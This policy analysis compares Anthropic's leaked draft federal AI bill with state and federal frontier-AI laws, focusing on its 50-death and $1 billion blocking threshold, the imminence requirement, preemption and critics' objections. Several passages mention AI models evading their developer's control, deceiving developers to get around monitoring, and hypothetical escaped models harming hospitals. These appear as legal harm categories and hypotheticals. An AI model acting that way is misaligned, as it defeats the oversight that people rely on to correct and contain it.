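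He admitted and took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic should not have packaged the language so that it looked like a finished bill, and the text was too broad in overriding state laws. He also wrote that he had not read the draft because it was not a serious push to pass a law. If it had been, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington discussing it with lawmakers. He said he had done a great deal of such work on SB 1047.

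The post does not mention the 50-death threshold, the $1 billion threshold or the requirement of an imminent threat, so Amodei neither defended nor withdrew the trigger. The draft's exact wording is good evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff were willing to present to Congress, but not of Amodei's own views, since he had not read it.

Amodei defended making the government go through a court. He wrote that agencies that must justify their decisions, for instance to a judge, are often stricter in practice, even though a general power to block models sounds stricter. Agencies with arbitrary power, he argued, are under no pressure to follow a rigorous process and may approve things too easily. He attributed some of Anthropic's disagreements with safety advocates to the company's experience of training and releasing models, which he thought gave it insight into how a law would work and what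 perverse incentives it might create.

The June episode gives this argument some support, since Commerce imposed a sweeping ban and dropped it 18 days later without publicly explaining the danger. But Amodei gave no examples of the stricter agencies he had in mind, and the need to win in court can discourage an agency from bringing cases it might lose. His argument is also about who should decide, and it would apply equally to a court that could block a model over a risk to ten people.

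Anthropic may never publish a revised threshold. Amodei wrote that he was not sure the company would draft legislative language again, and suggested that an informal framework that members of Congress could draw on for their own bills might work better.

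## Why critics called the bar too high

News outlets and a public petition attacked the 50-death figure, but most of the safety advocates and lawyers who studied the draft bill focused on other parts of it. Shakeel Hashim, Nathan Calvin and Charlie Bullock objected mainly to the court test, the rules for evaluators and the override of state laws. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI czar, thought the draft would regulate too many companies.

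Mowshowitz thought the figures were too high, but he most harshly criticized the requirement to show both that a threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent a catastrophe. He called this an "absurdly high bar" in his first analysis, which Novara Media quotes. Lowering the death threshold from 50 to 10 would have satisfied few of the safety advocates.

### The case for lower figures

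Mowshowitz's argument about the figures is mostly political. He thinks the complaint that harm thresholds were too high was just as valid when legislators first agreed on them as a compromise with industry. He recalls that opponents used to answer it with claims about what a lower threshold might cover. Some of these claims were reasonable and some were not, but together they created "nightmare scenarios" that made it hard to win support for lower figures.

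In his view, that changed in 2026, because the balance of power had shifted and people who wanted lower thresholds could point to "worked examples" such as the incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

If a legislator had proposed a five-death threshold in 2024, an opponent could have warned that a company would lose its main product because one criminal had asked a chatbot about chemistry, and supporters could have answered only with another hypothetical. After a real incident, both sides can ask whether a threshold would have covered it and whether blocking the model would have made sense.

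This supports lower thresholds but not any particular figure. It is also more relevant to the $1 billion threshold than to the 50-death one, because most of the incidents AI companies disclosed over the summer were intrusions into computer systems.

The three listed causes and the requirement of an imminent threat would still exclude most cases if the death threshold were lower. Without those conditions, a low threshold could turn an emergency power into a general one, because officials could probably link any widely used model to a risk of one death. A threshold of 10 would mainly add cases like an imminent cyberattack on a hospital that threatened 20 patients, where few people would want the government to stand aside.

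The same conditions limit what a lower threshold could achieve. If a judge decided that the attack on the hospital was not imminent, the government would lose whether the threshold was 10 deaths or 50.

The number matters even less for the disasters that most worry safety advocates. Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's comparison with workplace and chemical safety because mistakes with frontier AI could be impossible to undo and could include a permanent loss of human control over the future. A disaster on that scale would exceed any threshold Congress might consider, so officials would mainly have trouble proving that it was imminent. This probably explains why many safety advocates said little about the number.

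### Rules that only Congress could tighten

Hashim's complaint about rigidity would hold even if 50 deaths were the right threshold today. An agency can often tighten a safety rule with new regulations, and if it doesn't, a state can sometimes pass a stricter law. Hashim found that the draft would prevent both. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a "safe" model, and federal law would override the main state laws on frontier AI. Stronger rules would require another act of Congress.

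Limits set under other federal safety laws are easier to change. Under the Clean Air Act, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency sets limits on common air pollutants and must review them every five years, so it can respond to new research without waiting for Congress.

Hashim called the omission "indefensible" given how fast Anthropic expects AI to improve. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, might happen in 2027. A company that takes this possibility seriously has good reason to want a law that officials can update quickly.

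Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, linked the rigidity to preemption. If Congress was going to override many state safety laws, she argued, it should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Her argument is compatible with a federal law that replaces those state laws, as long as it could be strengthened later.

Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act, the draft's main rival, handles preemption in mostly the same way. LawAI, an AI law think tank, described the Act's earlier discussion draft as a compromise in which Representative Trahan had accepted "broad preemption of state AI laws". According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft goes further in one respect, because its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

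Fixed figures offer some protection against abuse, though Anthropic did not make this argument in answer to Hashim. An agency that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and a president who disliked AI regulation could tell Commerce to do so. Hashim himself saw the draft as the work of a company targeted by "a capricious executive branch." But Congress could limit this risk without ruling out rulemaking entirely, by letting Commerce only lower the threshold, or by requiring a review every two years.

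In his statement after the leak, Cimino offered some concessions on preemption, writing that Anthropic wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its own models. He said the draft included preemption at all because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. Mowshowitz replied that this was better than defending the original wording but still unacceptable, because Anthropic had promised to support preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard and the draft did not contain one.

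Bullock, who works at LawAI, was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require outside evaluations, public reports and whistleblower protections, which no frontier safety law enacted by Congress had done. But it looks weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because it would not license evaluators, whom Bullock expected to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available".

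According to Novara Media, Mowshowitz also thought people would be safer if legislators did nothing than if they passed the draft. His disagreement with Bullock is probably about how much protection state laws and the government's existing powers already provide. Someone who thinks they could stop a dangerous model will see the draft as a loss, while someone who thinks they provide little protection will see it as a modest gain.

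### "50 free kills"

The moral objection was that a company was telling the government how many people its products could endanger before officials might step in. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), first published by the investigative outlet The Lever, warned in its summary that the draft "would permit dozens of projected deaths" before the government intervened. Critics cited by Tech Times UK said that technology companies would "monetise human life". Wilkins called the threshold a "major caveat" to what otherwise looked like a federal kill switch.

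The complaint also came from the political right. In the magazine *The New American*, Kyrylenko introduced the draft by asking how many people must face death or serious injury before AI becomes a catastrophic threat.

In its petition *Tell Congress*, Civic Shout states the objection more carefully than most of the headlines. It acknowledges that the threshold concerns "predicted harm, not actual deaths", but asks why regulators should have to predict a catastrophe of that size before they can prevent one. It adds that nobody would let drug companies decide how many people a drug must harm before regulators could stop it.

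The comparison with drugs is partly fair. American drug law sets no minimum number of victims, and the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard to the public health". But Anthropic could only propose a number for AI, and Congress would decide whether to adopt it.

The word "permit" is harder to defend, because a limit on one government power does not make everything below the limit legal. Federal law lets the attorney general help local police investigate a "mass killing", which it defines as three or more killings in a single incident. Killing two people is still murder under state law. Neely (2026) makes the same point about the trigger in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, writing that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable".

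A high death threshold in a mass-killing law is harmless only because state law covers the smaller crimes. Whether the bill's 50-death trigger is equally harmless depends on what else could stop an AI model that threatened, say, 30 people.

People could still sue the developer, and prosecutors could still charge criminals who used the model. But these remedies mostly apply after people have died, and the critics' complaint is about prevention.

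The draft's effect on prevention is less clear. It would displace state disclosure and reporting laws that might have revealed the danger early. According to Civic Shout, it would also shield some safety records from public information requests. The draft would bar federal bodies other than Commerce from imposing suspensions. If that bar applies whatever the reason, an agency that deals with smaller dangers in its own field might be unable to act. Tech Times UK cautioned that the reported wording did not prove the government would lose every other legal option.

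Hashim says the draft would stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, but the draft defines a catastrophic risk as one above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. Read literally, it might still let a state judge stop a model that threatened 30 people, but not one that threatened 3,000. If Commerce could not prove that the larger threat was imminent, perhaps nobody could stop the more dangerous model. Anthropic can hardly have intended this. A judge might avoid it by reading the preemption clause more broadly, but that would also remove the state remedy for the smaller threat.

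A developer could still have to pay for a single death, so the phrase "free kills" is wrong about liability. It is more accurate about prevention, because under some readings of the draft, officials who expected a model to contribute to 30 deaths would have no legal way to stop it.

### What the two figures imply about the value of a life

The critics who accused Anthropic of putting a price on life did not calculate one. Treating the two thresholds as equivalent gives a simple figure:

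$1 billion ÷ 50 people = $20 million per person

Federal agencies use a comparable number, the value of a statistical life, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million, in 2025 dollars. The trigger implies $20 million per death, about 41% more. At the department's value, 50 deaths would be worth $710 million, and it would take about 70 to equal $1 billion.

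By this measure, the trigger does not undervalue people relative to property. But the comparison is only rough, partly because the trigger counts serious injuries and deaths equally. The FAA's *Treatment of the Values of Life and Injury in Economic Analysis*, guidance from the federal aviation regulator, values a "serious" injury, such as a crushed hand or several broken ribs, at 0.105 of a death. That is about $1.5 million at the current rate. The smallest group that could meet the casualty threshold, 51 people, can therefore represent very different amounts:

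| Harm to 51 people | Value at federal rates |
|---|---|
| All 51 die | $724 million |
| 20 die and 31 suffer serious injuries | $330 million |
| All 51 suffer serious injuries | $76 million |

The total in the last row depends heavily on what "serious" means. For accident records that do not grade injuries precisely, the FAA uses an average of 0.253 of a death per serious injury, which would raise that total to $183 million. Every total is still well below $1 billion.

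The value of a statistical life measures what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people each faced a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, and each would pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The FAA stresses that this does not put a value on life as such. The estimate is also uncertain. When the central estimate was $13.2 million, the FAA told analysts to test values from $7.9 million to $18.5 million. Scaling that range to the current estimate of $14.2 million would put its top at about $19.9 million, almost exactly the $20 million per death that the trigger implies.

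The comparison also changes over time. The department's value rose from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. At the same average rate, it would pass the trigger's implied $20 million per death in about 2035, unless Congress had changed one of the trigger's figures by then.

The ratio between the two thresholds, $20 million per death, cannot show whether they are too high. It would be the same if the trigger were 5,000 deaths or $100 billion, or five deaths or $100 million.

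The usual federal method gives critics a better argument than the ratio does. Suppose a model was almost certain to contribute to ten deaths, and a two-week delay would prevent them at a cost of $20 million. The federal method values preventing ten deaths at $142 million, so the delay would be easily justified. The trigger would rule out a blocking order however cheap the delay was, because ten deaths fall below its 50-death threshold, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test has no such threshold.

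### The charge of regulatory capture

Well before the leak, Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or a few leading companies in it, turns regulation to its own advantage. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), published in August, reports his charge that the company uses fear of AI to persuade the government to adopt rules that suit it. Sacks repeated the charge after another investor, Gavin Baker, said that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's account was secondhand and is weak evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress.

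In a post on 17 October that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks objected more specifically to the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, above which a model would count as frontier. He allowed that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but predicted that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The prediction is plausible for the computing test alone, because more companies will train models above any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper.

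But the October draft, last edited on 29 September, has a $500 million revenue test as well as the computing line, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). If a company had to meet both tests, as under Anthropic's June framework, most startups would be exempt whatever models they trained. If the revenue test only decided which companies had the heavier duties, Sacks would have a stronger point.

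Other critics feared the opposite kind of capture, in which the rules are too weak. Neely credited Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, which he thought far more useful than voluntary principles. But he warned that companies writing their own rules tend to set the bar "where the proposer can clear it". Wilkins discussed the draft in the context of the midterm elections, on which the leading AI companies had by then spent at least $55.7 million.

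These two accusations can both be true. A large company might accept evaluations and reports that smaller rivals would struggle to afford, while seeking protection from the one power that could remove its main product from the market. The draft roughly fits that description. A high harm threshold would protect OpenAI and Google too, so it gives Anthropic no advantage over them, but Anthropic was the company that had just lost access to its own models for more than two weeks.

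Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, also blamed self-interest, but of a more defensive kind. He thought Anthropic was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. That fear explains the draft better than a plan to crush competitors does, and it is consistent with Anthropic's stated concern about abuse. It also explains the word "imminent", which Anthropic added, better than it explains the figures Anthropic copied from California.

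## Harm thresholds in state AI laws

Anthropic took the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion, and most of the wording around them, from California's SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, whose definition of catastrophic risk is almost word for word the one Novara Media quoted from the draft bill. Cimino's statement that the threshold came from existing California law is accurate about the numbers.

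In SB 53, the definition determines which risks a developer must assess and write about, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model. The California and New York legislatures passed bills that used a harm threshold to block releases. Neither ban is in force today, and neither required an imminent threat.

### The state measures compared

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act became law in 2025, but the legislature soon replaced its text. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026) dates the signing of the replacement to 27 March 2026. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according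 to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 California's SB 53 is the only one of the three in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk "virtually identical". A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, has stalled. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, the day of its last committee deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026).

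In the table, "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and an "unsupervised" model is one that acts without meaningful human oversight.

| Measure | Status | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage | Listed causes | Required likelihood | What the threshold sets off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", undefined | At least $500 million | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; crime by a model with limited supervision; comparably grave harms | "Unreasonable risk" | Ban on release |
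| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | CBRN weapon; cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model; model evading control | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Risk assessment and disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, first version | Became law in 2025, replaced in March 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapon; crime by an unsupervised model | "Unreasonable risk" | Ban on deployment |
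| New York RAISE Act, amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Risk assessment and disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Risk assessment and disclosure, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in committee since May 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | CBRN weapon; crime by an unsupervised model | None, since the harm has already happened | Shield from liability |
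| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Biological weapon; cyberattack; model evading control | Foreseeable, material and imminent | Blocking order |

Anthropic's draft would apply to more models than the state laws, which cover only those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the draft's threshold. The causes of harm also differ, at least as the press has described the draft. SB 53 includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, SB 53's definition would probably not cover it, while the draft's might.

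SB 53 would also clarify some of the draft's unclear terms, if Anthropic copied the surrounding definitions too. California counts a model that evades the control of its developer "or user", so an AI agent that escaped the control of the company using it would qualify even if the developer could still shut it down. California also defines property as "tangible or intangible", which would make it easier to count corrupted data as damage. It would still be unclear whether lost sales count. California and New York both exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

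### What SB 53 requires at 50 people

SB 53 puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does to reduce that risk. With every new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. A company that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

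If a company's tests suggested that its new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent and kill 200 people, SB 53 would require the company to summarize the finding and follow its own framework. If the framework allowed a release with extra safeguards, the company could add them and release the model, and the Office of Emergency Services would have no power under the law to stop it.

California legislators seem to have expected developers to release some models that would pose a catastrophic risk. In July 2025 the bill still required developers to publish their reasons for any such release, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

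The exact number matters little in a law that requires companies to report on risks. A company can write about biological weapons or runaway models in general, and nobody has to prove how many people a particular model would kill. If the company is unsure whether an attack would kill 30 people or 80, it can still include the attack in its report. Under the draft bill, the government could lose its case over the same uncertainty, because officials would have to convince a judge that the risk exceeded the threshold.

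SB 53 also does not assign any agency to review the figures. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it is not required to do so for the definition of catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois will require annual reports that can recommend any change to their laws, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

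### Reports that start at one injury

A developer's duty to report incidents begins far below 50 casualties. SB 53 requires a report to the state within 15 days of discovering any of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
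- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A single injury, even a minor one, is enough for the theft and loss-of-control categories, and the deception category requires no injury. The amended New York law and the Illinois law use the same four categories but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

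The reporting requirements still leave a large gap. If a model stayed under control but helped a user poison 20 people, the developer would not have to report it, because such misuse is reportable only above the catastrophic threshold. The developer also would not have to report an escaped model that did $400 million in damage without hurting anyone.

Earlier versions of SB 53 left a smaller gap. In July 2025, the bill covered any unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that damaged property. Legislators later narrowed these categories, and the same committee's analysis of 11 September 2025 lists this among the changes they made to meet opponents' concerns.

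### "Imminent" in the state texts

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a risk to be foreseeable and material but sets no time limit. A company that expects terrorists to need two years to build a weapon with its model's help must therefore still assess that risk. The model in Case B, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of helping to kill 100,000 people, would almost certainly belong in the company's report, even if a judge would not call the harm imminent.

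SB 53 uses the word "imminent" elsewhere, in a rule about emergencies. If a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The rule has no minimum number of victims.

Anthropic's draft combines the two standards, taking the high casualty figure from California's definition of catastrophic risk and adding a requirement of imminence, which California uses only to speed up warnings. The term may well have come from workplace and chemical safety law, to which Cimino compared the draft's emergency procedure. Suppose an escaped model has already injured one hospital patient and is about to cut the power to 11 others. In California, the developer would have to alert the authorities within 24 hours, but under the draft, the Commerce Department could not get a blocking order because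 11 people are too few to meet the casualty threshold.

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30% for repeat violations. The fines applied only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

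The bill listed injunctions separately, without that condition. An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could have kept a model off the market. The compromise that Anthropic helped shape in 2024 therefore restricted early fines, but the bill as written would still have let a court stop a dangerous release before the threat was imminent.

### Two bans on risky releases

SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act are the closest state precedents for the draft's blocking power. Both barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of a "critical harm", and let the state attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The draft would also leave the decision to a court, so the main difference is what officials would have to prove.

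American judges usually decide whether a risk is unreasonable by weighing how likely and severe the harm is against the burden of avoiding it. That test can cover a small chance of an enormous disaster, even one that is years away, and it lets a judge consider whether an easy precaution would solve the problem. It is less predictable than a test with fixed conditions, so a company worried about hostile officials has a fair reason to dislike it.

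SB 1047 was the broader of the two bills. It did not define "mass casualties", so a judge would have had to choose a number. It also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which could have included harm caused by the faulty chemical-plant model, a case that falls outside the draft's three causes.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first RAISE Act, set its casualty threshold at 100 people, twice the figure in Anthropic's draft. New York legislators who wanted a strong safety law therefore accepted a higher number than the one critics attacked in October 2026. New York's ban would not have covered a model that threatened 80 people, but such a model could meet Anthropic's trigger if the threat was imminent.

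New York's ban was also weakened by its test for causation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's definition with RAISE's narrower test, under which harm must be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In the bill, that test applied only where another person inflicted the harm. That person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of the developer's activities, and preventable or reducible through better design or security. Most biological attacks would involve such a person, so the state could easily have lost in Case B, where the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, even though its ban did not require an imminent threat.

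Neither ban survived. In the passages of his veto message that the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. He did not criticize the size of the harms the bill covered in those passages, and he wrote that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting.

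In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace all of it with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text but kept parts of the original bill.

The resulting *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate, does not ban models based on their risk. It cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A large developer still may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, but that rule applies regardless of the model's risk.

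No state law in force had a blocking threshold that Anthropic could copy, but the company could have taken the "unreasonable risk" test from either of the two bills that legislatures had passed.

### SB 3444 and the liability shield

Illinois SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would use similar figures to protect developers from lawsuits. It counts a harm as critical if it kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. The developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow EU safety rules or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs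 Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it.

The shield would protect merely careless companies, and only in the worst disasters. If a developer's carelessness contributed to 99 deaths, the families could sue under ordinary law, but at 100 deaths they could lose that right.

Lowering the threshold in the draft bill would let the government block more models, but lowering it in SB 3444 would protect developers from more lawsuits. Someone who wants strong regulation should therefore prefer a low threshold in the draft bill and a high one in SB 3444, or no liability shield at all.

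SB 3444's definition closely resembles the one in the first RAISE Act, but a small change makes it broader. New York's bill counted crimes by unsupervised models only if the crimes required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, while SB 3444 also counts crimes of ordinary negligence. The broader wording would extend the shield in Illinois, whereas in New York it would have extended a ban on dangerous models.

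One example shows how differently the measures use their figures. Suppose an unsupervised model might carry out a cyberattack that kills 120 people:

- Under SB 53, the developer would have to assess and disclose the risk.
- Under the first RAISE Act, it could not have deployed the model if the risk was unreasonable.
- Under SB 3444, a careless developer that had met the bill's conditions would not have to compensate the victims' families after the attack.
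- Under the draft bill, the government could ask for a blocking order if the threat was imminent and nothing else could prevent it.

If the expected death toll fell to 80, nothing would change under SB 53 or the draft federal bill. But New York's ban would no longer apply, and the families could sue in Illinois.

### How 100 became 50

SB 1047 referred to mass casualties but never set a number. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, covered CBRN weapons that caused mass casualties, and cyberattacks or autonomous crimes that did at least $500 million in damage. By August 2024, legislators had added mass casualties to the cyberattack and crime categories, kept the $500 million figure, and provided for it to rise with inflation from 2026. The later bills doubled the figure to $1 billion but did not index it to inflation, so rising prices will gradually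 lower the threshold in real terms.

Several of the bills that followed used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, including the first RAISE Act, SB 53 as it stood in July 2025, and HB 3506, an Illinois bill that covered any "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such harm. HB 3506's wording is close enough to SB 53's to suggest that the drafters shared text.

California legislators cut SB 53's casualty figure from 100 to 50 between the bill's versions of 8 July and 5 September 2025. New York then adopted 50 along with much of California's text. Illinois used the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Anthropic says it also took its threshold from California. The agreement between the three state laws and the draft bill probably goes back to that one California edit rather than to a consensus.

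The lower number broadened SB 53, but other edits narrowed it. In July, the bill covered any model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The September version counted only cyberattacks by unsupervised models. The July version also counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which the September version cut to "a single incident".

A gang's attacks on 100 hospitals over three months would fit naturally under the deleted words "scheme, or course of conduct", and SB 1047 had expressly covered a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure. A developer fighting a blocking order under the draft bill could argue that Anthropic copied its definition from a legislature that had deliberately removed language covering such campaigns. Edits to a state bill would be weak evidence of what Congress meant, but they make it somewhat more likely that a judge would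 count the 100 attacks separately.

The change also doubled the implied value of a life from $10 million, which is below the Department of Transportation's figure, to $20 million, which is above it. If legislators had been trying to set a value on life, they would probably have changed the death and dollar thresholds together.

### The reasons on record

Neither of the Assembly committee's two analyses explains why 50 replaced 100. The July analysis summarizes the changes the committee itself proposed, which do not include a lower casualty figure. The September analysis lists 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address opposition. It understandably omits the new figure, which broadened the bill. The findings at the start of SB 53 explain why the state should focus on catastrophic risks but do not justify either number.

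The committee justified the listed causes in terms of "marginal risk", which a state working group on frontier models had recommended focusing on. The term means danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The committee argued that making a weapon of mass destruction or launching a large cyberattack used to require an expert, and that a frontier model could now supply the expertise. This is a sensible way to choose causes, but it would support a threshold of 20 people or 500 equally well.

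The committee's September summary referred to risks that would cause "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", leaving serious injuries out of the threshold. Some headlines about Anthropic's draft later did the same.

In the parts of their letter that the committee reproduced, the business groups that wanted SB 53 changed objected to the fines, the whistleblower rules, the disclosure of sensitive information and the focus on large companies, but they too raised no objection to the figures. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's view that such thresholds were a compromise with industry, although the two sides could have bargained over the number in private. Even then, one would not expect the threshold to fall from 100 deaths to 50 if companies had been getting their way. If Congress adopted the figure, it would have to give its own reasons.

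## Harm triggers in federal bills and EU law

The FRONTIER Act, the bill that critics most often preferred to Anthropic's draft, uses the same figures. As Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, the bill would let the government stop a model only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. That power would still be much easier to use than Anthropic's trigger, because the commerce secretary could act without a judge and would have less to prove.

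Members of Congress proposed stronger bills in November and December. Published accounts of these bills include no casualty figure. One of the bills would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, remove a model from the European market under a standard with no numerical threshold.

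| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Figure for blocking | What officials must show | Who decides | Approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Imminent risk that no alternative could prevent | Federal judge | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In House committees | More than 50 people or $1 billion | "Present or impending" risk | Commerce secretary, with court review later | No |
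| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed by Trahan | None reported | That the model is dangerous | Federal government | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | None reported | Nothing, since the developer needs approval | Federal government | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None reported | Unacceptable danger, or "serious and immediate danger" in an emergency | Commerce secretary | Testing and federal standards |
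| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced in 2025 | None | That the developer did not take part in testing | Energy Department | Participation in testing |
| EU AI Act | In force | None | That action is "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | No |

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency power

The July bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the draft's sponsors turned its part on frontier models into a bill in seven weeks, and four other members from both parties cosponsored it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

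The introduced text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The process has four stages:

1. **Provisional order.** The secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts 45 days at most.
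2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the Commerce Department. The secretary must then decide within 30 days, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** This requires a written finding that sets out the facts. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding.
4. **Court review.** The developer can now challenge the order in the federal District Court for the District of Columbia. The judge can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

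Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm, the risk must be present or impending, but the deaths can be months away. The secretary could therefore stop the virus-designing model on the day of its release, whereas a judge applying Anthropic's draft might refuse because the deaths were eight months away.

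A 1-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths (Case B) could also qualify if the secretary considered it material. The 40 near-certain hospital deaths in Case A would not qualify, because the FRONTIER Act has the same 50-death threshold as the draft.

Anthropic's draft would also require officials to show that nothing short of a blocking order could prevent the catastrophe. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must describe any fix that would remove the danger, but can still issue an order if one exists. If a developer promised to repair a faulty safeguard within a week, the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend the model for that week. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could argue that the government had not met its burden because the repair would be enough.

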